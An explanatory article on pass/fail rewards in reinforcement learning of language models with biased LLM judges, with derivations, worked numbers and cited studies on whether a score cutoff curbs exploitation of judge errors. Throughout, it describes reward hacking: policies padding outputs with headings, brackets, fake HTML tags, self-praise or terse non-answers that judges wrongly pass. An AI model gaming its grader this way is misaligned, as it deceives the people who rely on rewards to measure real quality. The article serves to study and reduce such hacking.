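# Pass/fail rewards and judge bias: how training raises the pass rate, and what a cutoff does to exploitable errors

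## What is a pass/fail reward, and why use one with a biased judge?

A pass/fail reward is a training signal with two values. A language model writes an output, a grader checks it, and the model receives 1 if the output passes and 0 if it fails. Developers use these rewards in reinforcement learning, the stage of training where a model improves by trial and error on its own outputs.

Mathematics and programming are familiar uses of pass/fail rewards. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes how the reasoning models of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried different approaches to maths and code problems during training and received a reward of 1 for success. A program can compare a final number with the known answer, or run code against tests, so the grade is rarely in dispute. An essay or a piece of advice is harder to grade because no program can check it,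 so developers often use another language model as the grader. Those graders make systematic errors, and the model being trained can learn to earn reward by exploiting them. One common response is to reduce the grader's fine-grained score to a pass or a fail.

### How the training works

The model being trained is called the *policy*, which in reinforcement learning means a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, that rule is a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt, so asking the same question eight times may produce eight different answers, some kinds more often than others. Training changes those probabilities. The *base model* is the policy before this reinforcement learning begins, though it has usually been through plenty of other training.

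Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the training loop. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, a grader scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the policy's weights so that answers with good scores become more likely. The adjusted policy then generates a new batch of answers, and the loop repeats, often thousands of times. Training this way requires no example answers, but it can only reinforce what the policy already produces at least occasionally, because the grader can't score an output that never appears.

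Much recent work runs this loop with group relative policy optimization, or *GRPO*. The algorithm samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's mean, usually dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation. Lambert describes the effect as making the model more like the answers marked correct and less like the others. If two answers in a group of eight pass, the mean reward is 0.25, so each passing answer is 0.75 above the mean and each failing answer is 0.25 below it. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no learning signal.

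In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small policy of 1.5 billion parameters for 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. One run therefore required grading 76,800 answers, far more than a person could read.

Many set-ups also include a *KL penalty*, which charges the policy for moving away from the base model's distribution. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The training then maximizes

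$$\text{average reward} \;-\; \beta \times \text{divergence from the base model},$$

where the developer chooses $\beta$. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to its starting point, and with $\beta = 0$ only the reward matters. Lambert notes that the penalty has become less common with the move to reasoning models, and that many developers switch it off entirely. Lyu and colleagues ran without it. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, who trained models to state fewer falsehoods, kept a small one, with $\beta$ at 0.001 for their larger model and 0.003 for the smaller.

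### Judges, scores and biases

The *judge* is whatever grades the outputs. It may be an automatic checker, a reward model (a network that learned to predict people's preferences) or a general language model with grading instructions. Language models serve as judges mostly where a rule cannot grade the output. They can compare a free-form answer with a reference, or assess qualities that are hard to write into a program. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used a rule-based reward for reasoning tasks on the grounds that a reward assigned by a model becomes more open to exploitation as training progresses.

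In this section's example, a judge reads an answer and gives it a *score* from 0 to 10. The developer sets a *cutoff* of 7, so an answer passes if it scores 7 or above and otherwise fails. That pass or fail is the *verdict*, and the policy receives it as a reward of 1 or 0. The judge has one known flaw. It adds a point for headings and bold text, regardless of the answer's content.

That extra point is a *bias*, a systematic part of the score that does not reflect the quality the designer wants. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the idea as a sum:

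$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}.$$

Noise makes the judge score a little too high one time and a little too low the next, and these errors tend to cancel over many thousands of gradings. A bias toward formatting doesn't cancel, because a formatted answer gets its point every time, and a policy that formats more earns more reward. The same work defines reward hacking as optimization pressure building up on the bias term instead of on true quality.

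The one-point figure is a round number for illustration, but judges with this flaw exist. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five language models on pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the markup that produces headings and bold text. An unbiased judge should have called each pair a tie. The paper measured bias as the share of pairs in which a judge chose markdown minus the share in which it chose plain prose, so an even-handed judge scores 0 and one that always picks markdown scores 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68 and Llama 3.3-70B 0.40. Only GPT-4o, at 0.10, was close to neutral.

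Some of this preference may be good taste, since markdown may be easier to read. Two human annotators compared 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four judges that strongly favored markdown chose it 73% to 97% of the time. So people may also favor markdown slightly, but much less than those judges do. The sample is small, the five judges are all models from 2024 and 2025, and comparing two answers is a different task from scoring one out of 10. Soumik's figures therefore make a formatting bias a realistic assumption, but they don't establish how large it is for any particular judge.

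A biased score leads to a *false positive* only when the judge passes an output that a correct grader would fail. If an answer deserves an 8 and its headings lift it to 9, the score is wrong but the verdict is still right. If an answer deserves 6.5 and its headings lift it to 7.5, above the cutoff, the judge has produced a false positive. Some false positives are much cruder. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, cite false-positive rates of 35% to 66.8% for language-model judges when an answer merely opens with a phrase about solving the problem step by step. Lyu and colleagues report that some judges accept a lone opening brace as a correct answer to a maths problem.

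Many judges don't state a score, and only reply yes or no when the developer asks whether an answer is correct. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, treats these judges like those that do state scores, modelling each verdict as a hidden score that the judge compares with one cutoff. Nobody can check this assumption about what goes on inside the judge from the verdicts alone, but it lets one framework cover both kinds of judge, including what happens to a bias in the hidden score.

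### The case for the cutoff

An obvious alternative is to use the 0-to-10 score directly as the reward, and Chen and colleagues call a 0–10 quality rating from a language model common practice. But such a rating may respond weakly to what a designer cares about most. In one of their examples, correcting the factual error in a response raised the judge's score by just 0.1. If headings add a full point and correcting an error adds a tenth of one, a policy will probably learn to add headings first.

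Graded scores have gone wrong in practice too. For *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), researchers trained a model on school-level maths problems and rewarded it with a small language model's rating of correctness from 1 to 5. Without any regularization the rating rose sharply, while accuracy on the test set peaked early. The model had started to fill its outputs with surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. (A KL penalty held this back considerably, so the graded score was not the only thing at fault.)

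Turning a graded score into a pass or a fail, which the literature calls *binarizing* it, changes what the formatting point is worth:

| Score in plain prose | Score with headings and bold | Gain under the graded score | Gain under pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1 point | none, fails both times |
| 6.5 | 7.5 | 1 point | from fail to pass |
| 8 | 9 | 1 point | none, passes both times |

Better formatting increases the reward for every answer under the graded score, but only for the middle row under pass/fail. Formatting that raises a passing answer from an 8 to a 9 or a 10 earns nothing extra. Far below the cutoff, it earns nothing because the answer still fails. Pass/fail is meant to leave the policy with little to gain from style and a lot to gain from turning bad answers into good ones.

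Chen and colleagues make a similar argument for their own reward, which is 1 if a judge finds no contradiction between a response and a set of retrieved documents and 0 otherwise. They say a binary reward "inherently resists reward hacking" because it gives no partial credit for stylistic changes that can mislead a graded score. They add that it gives a cleaner training signal and spares the developer from designing a continuous reward. The wish to prevent hacking seems to be widespread. Cai and colleagues, whose main subject is how to correct training for wrong verdicts, say that many systems binarize their rewards to reduce verifier hacking, meaning the exploitation of whatever checks the answers. This is their account of why developers use a cutoff, and it should not count as evidence that the cutoff works.

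The cutoff discards information even when the judge is perfect. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that binarizing treats all outputs above the threshold as equally good and all outputs below it as equally bad. Scores of 2 and 6.9 both earn a reward of 0, so improving from 2 to 6.9 does not increase the reward.

Someone also has to choose the number. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) reports on a task in which a model predicts a vector of preferences and earns a reward of 1 if the prediction is similar enough to the truth. With a similarity threshold below about 0.80 nearly every prediction earned the reward, so it no longer singled out the good ones. At 0.95 almost none did, and a standard training algorithm reached only 4.33 on the task's measure, against 55.33 with the threshold at 0.85. (Part of that drop may come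 from a stricter measure at the higher threshold, but a reward that almost never arrives is a problem in any case.)

### Why the cutoff might not work

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the pass/fail reward as "two plateaus with a cliff". For a single answer, this description is accurate. Raising the answer's score from 3 to 5 leaves the reward at 0, and raising it from 8 to 9 leaves the reward at 1. Seen this way, a formatting bias looks almost harmless, because the extra point usually doesn't change the reward.

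Training adjusts a policy, which produces many different answers, to raise their *average* reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, that average is the share of outputs that pass, or the *pass rate*. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the pass rate for a single prompt and describes ordinary reinforcement learning as maximizing its expected value. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) reaches the same result for REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms: with 0/1 rewards, it maximizes the probability of an answer labelled correct, averaged over the questions. The judge assigns these labels, so they include its errors.

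The pass rate changes gradually as the policy changes, perhaps from 40% to 40.3% and then to 40.7%. Suppose the policy starts using headings a little more often and nothing else changes. Answers that would have scored 4 still fail and those that would have scored 8 still pass, but some that would have scored 6.5 now score 7.5 and pass. This raises the pass rate, and so the average reward, without making the answers any better.

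Chen and colleagues also found direct evidence that a binary reward can be exploited. When they set the KL penalty too low, the policy produced very short, uninformative responses. These passed because a response that makes few claims contradicts few documents. Tripling the penalty fixed this, which suggests that the binary reward alone did not prevent exploitation in that experiment.

So it is unclear whether the cutoff removes the formatting bias from training or only hides it. If it only hides it, the extra point would still affect the rewards for answers near 7, but the ones and zeros in the training record would not reveal this. It is also unclear whether the policy's outputs end up clustered just above the cutoff, since a 7.1 earns as much as a 9.5.

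## How can training improve a reward that has only two values?

An optimizer improves a network by changing each weight slightly in whichever direction raises the reward. This requires the reward's *gradient*, the list of slopes showing how quickly the reward changes with each weight. A pass/fail reward doesn't seem to have a useful gradient. If a policy always produced the same answer to a prompt, a small change in that answer's score would almost never change the reward, because the reward's slope is zero at every score except the cutoff, where the reward jumps and has no slope.

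Random sampling gives the average of a two-valued reward a slope that training can use. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a step-shaped reward with random noise added to its input. For any single draw of the noise, the reward is still a step, but its average over many draws is the probability that the noisy input lands on the upper side, which is a smooth curve. Taking the slope of this average gives the right answer, but taking the slope for each draw and then averaging the slopes gives exactly zero. Because every sample gives zero, the wrong estimate also looks perfectly precise.

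A language model needs no added noise, because it already samples its outputs. Write $\pi(y)$ for the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ produces the output $y$, and $v(y)$ for the verdict on that output, 1 or 0. The average reward on a prompt is the pass rate:

$$J(\theta) = P(\text{score} \ge \text{cutoff}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, v(y).$$

Changing the policy's weights smoothly changes the probability that it produces each text, while the verdict on each text stays the same. The optimizer works on the pass rate $J$, which therefore varies smoothly with the weights, even though the verdict $v$ still jumps between fail and pass at the cutoff.

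### From verdicts to an update

The gradient of $J$ is $\sum_y v(y) \nabla \pi(y)$, where $\nabla$ stands for the slopes with respect to all the weights. This sum runs over every possible text, so nobody can compute it directly. A fact from calculus turns it into something that sampling can estimate. The slope of a logarithm is the slope of the thing inside divided by the thing itself, so $\nabla \pi(y) = \pi(y) \nabla \log \pi(y)$, and

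$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi(y)\, v(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y) = \mathbb{E}\left[v(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\right].$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own outputs. The trainer samples some answers, collects their verdicts, and computes the change to the weights that would make each answer more likely. That change is $\nabla \log \pi(y)$, known as the *score function* (unrelated to the judge's score). Multiplying by the verdict keeps the changes for passing answers and drops the rest.

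Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, proved that updates of this form follow the gradient of expected reward on average, and named the family REINFORCE. The derivation never uses a derivative of the judge. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) makes the general point that the method needs only the final value of the function it optimizes, so that function can be a black box. The method therefore works with a judge that returns only yes or no.

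In a language model, $\log \pi(y)$ is a sum with one term for each token (a word or word fragment) in the answer, and the single verdict multiplies every term. Williams noted that the version of REINFORCE for sequences spreads credit or blame uniformly over all past steps, and he found it especially slow. If a formatted answer passes, the tokens in its headings get the same credit as those in its argument. Over many samples their credit should diverge, because tokens that don't affect the verdict also appear in failing answers.

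Most implementations also subtract a *baseline*, such as the average reward, from the verdict. This doesn't change the average update because, as Walder and Karkhanis (2025) explain in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, a constant multiplied by $\nabla \log \pi(y)$ averages to zero. (The probabilities of all outputs always sum to 1, so they can't all rise at once.) The baseline can, however, make the update much less noisy. It also lets failures affect the update, since a failing answer now has a negative weight and becomes less likely. Strictly, the baseline for an answer shouldn't depend on that answer's own reward, so Walder and Karkhanis use the mean of the other rewards in the batch. GRPO's group mean includes the answer itself, but before the division by the standard deviation this only shrinks the average update, by one eighth in a group of eight.

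The formula can also be read as imitation. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) studies training a model to copy only the outputs that succeeded. He shows that the first small step of this training points in exactly the same direction as REINFORCE with a 0/1 reward, and differs in size by a factor of $1/p$, where $p$ is the pass rate. So pass/fail training makes the policy more like its own outputs that passed, whatever they have in common.

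Over many rounds, training on a pass/fail reward can turn a small difference in pass rate into a strong preference for the better option. In an example Russo presents as a case where copying successes works badly, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and a policy starts by picking each equally often. Copying the successes once raises the better option's share from 50% to just 50.5%. But each round multiplies the odds of picking it by 505/495, so after about 230 exact rounds its share would reach 99%. Ordinary updates are noisier than this idealized calculation.

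### An example with numbers

Suppose the scores of a policy's answers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the cutoff is 7, and training can move only the mean score $\mu$. Williams's formula then gives the score function as the answer's score minus $\mu$.

If the mean is 6 and eight sampled answers score 4.9, 5.3, 5.6, 5.9, 6.1, 6.5, 6.8 and 7.4, only the last one passes. It contributes 7.4 − 6 = 1.4 and the other seven contribute 0, so the estimated slope is 1.4 / 8 = 0.175. The exact slope is 0.242, so the estimate is rough, but it is positive, and calculating it doesn't require the judge's reward to have a slope.

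| Mean score | Pass rate | Slope of the pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3% | 0.054 |
| 6 | 15.9% | 0.242 |
| 7 | 50.0% | 0.399 |
| 8 | 84.1% | 0.242 |
| 9 | 97.7% | 0.054 |

The slope equals the height of the bell curve at the cutoff, which measures how many answers score close enough to 7 for a small shift to carry them across. Raising the mean from 6 to 6.1 increases the pass rate from 15.9% to 18.4%. That is a gain of about 0.025, roughly a tenth of the slope of 0.242. The average answer fails at both means, and most individual verdicts don't change. At a mean of 9, the average answer passes, but the slope is still above zero because a few answers fall short.

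The example adjusts the mean directly, but a real policy has millions or billions of weights, and training may raise its mean score in several ways. The calculation is the same whether the answers get better or merely suit the judge more. Training can also change the spread of scores. At a mean of 5, a wider spread would raise the pass rate because more answers would reach 7.

Walder and Karkhanis test their own method on a similar toy problem, where the policy is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. The reward is $x^2$ between 0 and 1 and drops to zero beyond 1, so it has a cliff at its highest point. The average reward is again a smooth curve in the policy's mean, and its peak lies short of the cliff. (A mean of exactly 1 would put half the samples over the edge.)

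### What the common algorithms climb

Few language-model trainers use plain REINFORCE, but Davis and Recht show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that several popular algorithms also perform gradient ascent on increasing functions of the pass rate $p$. For plain REINFORCE, the function is $p$ itself. For rejection sampling, which averages its update over only the passing answers and skips the prompt if there are none, it is close to $\log p$. For GRPO, it is close to $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$.

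The GRPO result arises because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. A reward that is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing the slope of $p$ by this gives the slope of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, so training works to maximize $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves the same result separately.

Both proofs replace the group's mean and standard deviation with their exact values, which a group of eight can only approximate. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the update from a finite group as the group's standard deviation times the contrast between its correct and incorrect answers. If $m$ of $G$ answers pass, that standard deviation is $\sqrt{m(G-m)}/G$. In *Prompts Live on an Arc*, Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026) average over the possible values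 of $m$ to get an exact formula for the expected update. The table applies these results to the normal example, with the exact formula in the last column.

| Mean score | Slope of $p$ | Slope of $\log p$ | Slope of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | GRPO with groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 2.37 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 1.53 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
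| 9 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Dividing by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ doubles the slope at a mean of 7, the cutoff, and multiplies it by 6.7 at a mean of 5 or 9. This reduces the ratio of the slope at the cutoff to the slope two points away from 7.4 to 2.2. With groups of eight, the ratio rises to 5.3, because so many groups at a mean of 5 or 9 are all passes or all fails.

Every entry in the table is positive, so on a single prompt all these algorithms favor the same changes and differ in step size. Davis and Recht note that if the model is flexible enough, the best attainable policy is also the same for every function, and it puts all its probability on answers that the grader marks correct. They "do not see a reason to prefer" any of these functions to $p$ itself. The choice can matter when many prompts share the same weights, because GRPO gives prompts with a low pass rate more influence than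 plain REINFORCE does.

These results describe the average direction of a step. They leave out GRPO's *clipping*, which limits how much one batch can change the policy, and they don't guarantee where training ends up. Williams discusses a simple two-option learner that moves toward the better option on average at every step but still has some chance of settling permanently on the worse one, because a run of early luck can drive the better option's probability to zero.

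### When there is no signal

If a policy has a pass rate of exactly 0 on a prompt, every sample gets the same verdict and the estimated gradient is zero. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, prove this for a policy that is certain of one wrong answer. Raising the probability of a correct answer would increase the reward, but the policy never samples one, so training has nothing to reinforce. The gradient is also zero at a pass rate of exactly 1, because the reward cannot increase any further, even if the judge passed some answers it should have failed.

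Finite groups extend these dead zones to pass rates that are merely close to 0 or 1. A group of $G$ answers is unanimous, and so gives GRPO no signal, with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

At a pass rate of 2.3%, about 83% of groups of eight contain no pass. At 15.9% the figure is 25%, and at 50% fewer than one group in a hundred is all passes or all failures. The same pattern holds in reverse as the pass rate rises above 50%, where the wasted groups consist entirely of passes. Sampling 64 answers per prompt instead of eight cuts the share of groups without a pass at 2.3% from 83% to 23%, but it takes eight times the sampling.

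Unanimous groups are common. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports on a run with groups of eight on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Of 16,882 training steps, 58.77% produced groups with identical rewards, and the share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. Okonkwo and colleagues put the share at about half of a uniformly sampled batch and say that it grows as the policy improves. The share would grow if training turned mixed groups into unanimous passes faster than it turned unanimous failures into mixed groups.

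A KL penalty still acts on these prompts. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 MATH problems on which a small model had either passed all 512 attempts or failed all 512. Training on them produced no reward signal, so the penalty dominated the update and mostly kept the model near its starting point.

Even when some answers pass, a low pass rate makes the gradient noisy. Li and Ng describe an update that is almost always zero and occasionally a large spike. By their formula, the variance grows relative to the average update as $p$ falls, but the variance itself shrinks, although they call it extremely high at small $p$. In the normal example without a baseline, estimating the slope with a standard error of 10% takes around 4,400 answers at a mean of 5 and 210 at a mean of 7. Subtracting the pass rate as a baseline reduces these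 to about 4,200 and 60.

Ordinary training can therefore fail completely when the initial pass rate is very low. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, methods that maximize expected reward failed on a maze task when the initial policy succeeded 0.01% of the time. At that rate, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight attempts would contain a success. The paper's method, which gives more weight to rare high rewards, did learn from those policies. Walder and Karkhanis also report that ordinary training stalled on difficult sets of problems, and that rewarding a batch for its best answer restarted learning.

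Davis and Recht say that every version of the algorithm needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes. Likewise, training can't strengthen a way of fooling the judge that the policy has never sampled.

### Noise in the judge

So far, the judge has scored a given answer the same way every time. If its scores vary from one grading to the next, the reward becomes smooth in a second way.

Suppose the judge adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 before comparing the score with 7. An answer with an average score of 6 then passes 2.3% of the time, and one with an average of 6.4 passes 11.5% of the time. Training can therefore favor the 6.4 answer even though both usually fail, whereas without the noise both would always fail and receive the same reward. The noise also leaves a little to gain above the cutoff, since an answer that averages 8 fails 2.3% of the time and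 one that averages 9 almost never fails.

Williams applied the same algebra to artificial neurons. A unit that switches on when a noisy input exceeds a threshold is equivalent to one that switches on with a probability that rises smoothly with the input. His theorem about REINFORCE also allows the reward for a given output to be random, provided its distribution doesn't change over time. The gradient is therefore still valid when verdicts are noisy, but it is the gradient of the pass rate under the noisy judge.

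The policy's variation and the judge's noise combine neatly in the normal case. If the policy's scores have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the judge's noise has standard deviation $\tau$, the pass rate is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - 7}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With both equal to 1, a policy with a mean of 5 passes 7.9% of the time instead of 2.3%, and the slope there rises from 0.054 to 0.104. At a mean of 7 the slope falls from 0.399 to 0.282. The noise spreads the incentive over a wider range of scores and weakens it at the cutoff, and it does so by making more of the verdicts wrong.

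Judge noise cannot replace variation in the policy's answers. It makes the reward depend smoothly on an answer's score, but training still needs different answers to compare. If a GRPO group contains eight identical answers and a noisy judge passes three of them, the rewards differ, but the three positive and five negative weights all multiply the same log-probability gradient. Because the weights sum to zero, the terms cancel exactly.

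### A pass drawn at random

The judge at the far end of this range is so noisy that the cutoff has no effect of its own. With scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it passes each answer with a probability equal to its score, so an answer that scores 7 out of 10 passes 70% of the time. Russo calls this a faithful binary reward. Its average equals the average score, so maximizing the pass rate is the same as maximizing the graded score.

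A pass/fail reward with a random cutoff matches the graded reward on average. If the developer draws a new cutoff between 0 and 10 for every answer, with all values equally likely, an answer that scores 7 passes 70% of the time. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* shows that the expected graded reward equals the pass rate averaged over all possible cutoffs.

The policy in this set-up receives only a 1 or a 0, but its expected reward still rises with each point of the judge's score. Raising an answer from 2 to 3 increases its chance of passing by ten percentage points, and so does raising it from 8 to 9. If headings add a point to the judge's score, they increase the chance of passing by ten percentage points for every answer with room for the extra point, just as they would add a point under the graded reward. Having only two reward values therefore doesn't protect against a bias in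 the score, and any protection has to come from keeping the cutoff fixed.

A fixed cutoff changes what training optimizes. Russo treats it as a *proxy reward*, which may or may not agree with the average score, and gives an example with 100 options. Ninety-nine of them have an average score of 0.5 but are volatile, often scoring near 0 or 1. The remaining option averages 0.9 and rarely strays far from it. With a moderately high cutoff, imitating the passes improves the average score faster than the faithful reward does, because the cutoff separates the good option more sharply from the rest. At a cutoff of 0.8, the good option passes 92% of the time and a typical volatile one passes 30%. At 0.99, the good option passes 1.5% of the time and a typical volatile one 6.4%, so training on the verdicts would move the policy away from the best option and lower the policy's average score.

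## Does a cutoff remove the judge's bias?

A cutoff removes some of the judge's bias from the reward and keeps the rest, because the verdict still comes from a score that contains the bias. Ignoring the judge's noise, an answer's score is

$$S = Q + B,$$

where $Q$ is the score a correct grader would give and $B$ is the bias. In the running example, $B$ is 1 for an answer with headings and 0 for an answer without them. An answer passes if $Q + B \ge 7$, so a 6 with headings earns the same reward as a 7 in plain prose.

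Suppose training can only shift the average quality $q$ and the average bias $b$ of a policy's answers, without changing how widely the scores spread. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the pass rate is

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{q + b - 7}{\sigma}\right).$$

Only the sum $q + b$ appears, so the pass rate has the same slope in quality as in bias. The raw score also treats the two alike, since a tenth of a point of either raises the average score by a tenth. In terms of the policy's weights,

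$$\nabla p = f \,(\nabla q + \nabla b),$$

where $f$ is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff and the bracket is the gradient under the raw score. On a single prompt, then, the cutoff rescales the gradient and leaves its direction as it was. If headings are easier to learn than better arguments, a pass/fail reward favors headings by the same ratio as a graded one.

The value of $f$ varies by prompt, and prompts with scores near 7 get the most weight. This can tilt training toward quality or toward bias, depending on which is easier to raise on those prompts.

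Quality and bias can also rise by different amounts when their slopes are equal. Pass/fail training makes a policy more like its own passing outputs, which tend to be especially high in whichever component varies most. If quality and bias vary independently, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8, the score has a standard deviation of 1. With a mean score of 6, the outputs that pass average 7.53. Of that 1.53-point advantage, 0.55 is quality and 0.98 is bias, in proportion to their variances of 0.36 and 0.64. Weighting the outputs by their raw scores would raise quality and bias in the same 0.36 to 0.64 ratio, so the cutoff doesn't change the balance between them here either.

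### When the cutoff does change the direction

The result depends on each change adding a constant to every score. If a change also widens the spread of scores, a pass/fail reward favors it when the mean is well below the cutoff, but can count against it when the mean is higher. Suppose one change adds one point of quality to every answer, and a trick adds two points of bias to a random half of them. Both raise the average score by 1, so they are worth the same under the raw score. At a mean of 5, the extra quality raises the pass rate from 2.3% to 15.9%, while the trick raises it to 26.1%. At a mean of 8, the pass rate is 97.7% with the extra quality and 92.0% with the trick.

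The equivalence also fails when an exploit adds many points at once. The table compares a one-point improvement in every answer with an exploit that adds four points. Under the raw score, the exploit is always worth four times as much.

| Mean score before | Pass rate gained from 1 point | Pass rate gained from 4 points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.6 points | 95.4 points | 7.0 |
| 6 | 34.1 points | 84.0 points | 2.5 |
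| 7 | 34.1 points | 50.0 points | 1.5 |
| 8 | 13.6 points | 15.9 points | 1.2 |

Under the raw score, an exploit that adds four points is worth four times as much as a real improvement of one point. With a cutoff, the exploit is worth hardly more than the improvement when most answers already pass. When nearly all answers fail, as at a mean of 5, the exploit is worth more than four times as much, because one point rarely lifts an answer to the cutoff and four points nearly always do. At a mean of 6, most answers still fail, but one point lifts enough of them to the cutoff to keep the ratio below four.

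Some errors are large enough to carry any answer over. A lone opening brace that a judge accepts as the solution to a maths problem has a quality of about 0 and a bias of at least 7. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* builds an error of this kind on purpose. Its training set-up uses two judges, one that grades the task and one that only detects a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and adds 0.5 to the score when it finds it. In its analysis, the paper counts a task score above 0.5 as success. If a developer used that line as a cutoff on the combined score, self-praise would be enough to pass any answer with a task score above zero. (The paper's own runs used graded rewards.)

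### What the cutoff removes and what it keeps

A one-point bonus for headings changes the verdict only when the answer's quality is at least 6 and below 7. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, adding headings to every answer raises the pass rate by 34 percentage points at an average quality of 6, by 2 points at 9 and by 0.1 points at 3. If the reward were the raw score, headings would add a full point in all three cases. The cutoff therefore removes most of the incentive to add headings on very easy and very hard prompts, but keeps it on prompts in between.

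If training raises a policy's average quality from 3 to 9, though, the policy moves through the range where headings increase its reward, and it may start using them there. Once its answers score well above 7, dropping the headings would barely lower its pass rate but wouldn't raise it, so a pass/fail reward can stop reinforcing the habit without discouraging it.

With a cutoff of 7, outputs also earn no extra reward for scoring higher. This is an advantage over the raw score, because training on the raw score shifts more probability to an exploit with a very high score than to honest work that scores well. The judge's bias still affects the reward when it turns a fail into a pass or, for a feature the judge dislikes, a pass into a fail.

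### The base model conditioned on passing

The slopes describe a small step from the current policy. A KL penalty makes it possible to calculate where training would end if the optimizer were perfect and the policy could represent any distribution. Write $\pi_0$ for the base model, $r(y)$ for the reward and

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

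for the penalized objective. Now define a new distribution by multiplying each base probability by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for $\pi_0$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta).$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions match, so the best policy is $\pi_\beta$. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) also starts from this standard result.

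Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out what it implies for a pass/fail reward. Every passing output has its probability multiplied by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, and every failing output by 1, before the division by $Z$. If one passing output was three times as likely as another under the base model, it remains three times as likely. Only the balance between passes and fails changes. With a base pass rate of $p_0$, the new pass rate is

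$$\frac{p_0\, e^{1/\beta}}{1 - p_0 + p_0\, e^{1/\beta}}.$$

With a base pass rate of 10%, a $\beta$ of 0.5 raises the pass rate to 45%, and a $\beta$ of about 0.23 raises it to 90%. With a base pass rate of 50%, Dymetman calculates that a $\beta$ of 0.45 is enough to reach 90%. The same $\beta$ can therefore have quite different effects on different prompts, and he suggests that developers choose a target pass rate instead.

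As $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, the failing outputs vanish and the policy becomes the base model conditioned on passing:

$$\pi_*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)}{p_0} \text{ if } y \text{ passes, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Dymetman calls this the *filtered model* and proves that it is the closest to the base model in KL divergence of all distributions that always pass. A developer could sample from it without training by drawing answers from the base model and discarding those that fail. Pass/fail training that reached this ideal would exploit the judge exactly as much as discarding failures would. The developer could then estimate how many exploits to expect by carefully grading a sample of the base model's passes, and any excess in the trained policy would have to come from the training process.

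### Two worked cases

Two invented cases show when this ideal protects against exploits. The figures are arithmetic from the formula above, with no experiment behind them.

In one case, honest work can pass. Of the base model's samples, 9% are honest answers that score 8, 1% are exploits that score 10, and the other 90% score 5 and fail. In the other case, honest work always fails. It makes up 99% of samples and scores 6, and the remaining 1% are exploits that score 7.5. The table gives exploits as a share of all outputs.

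| | Base model | Pass/fail, β = 0.5 | Pass/fail, β near 0 | Raw score, β = 0.5 | Raw score, β near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work can pass | 1% | 5% | 10% | 86% | 100% |
| Honest work always fails | 1% | 7% | 100% | 17% | 100% |

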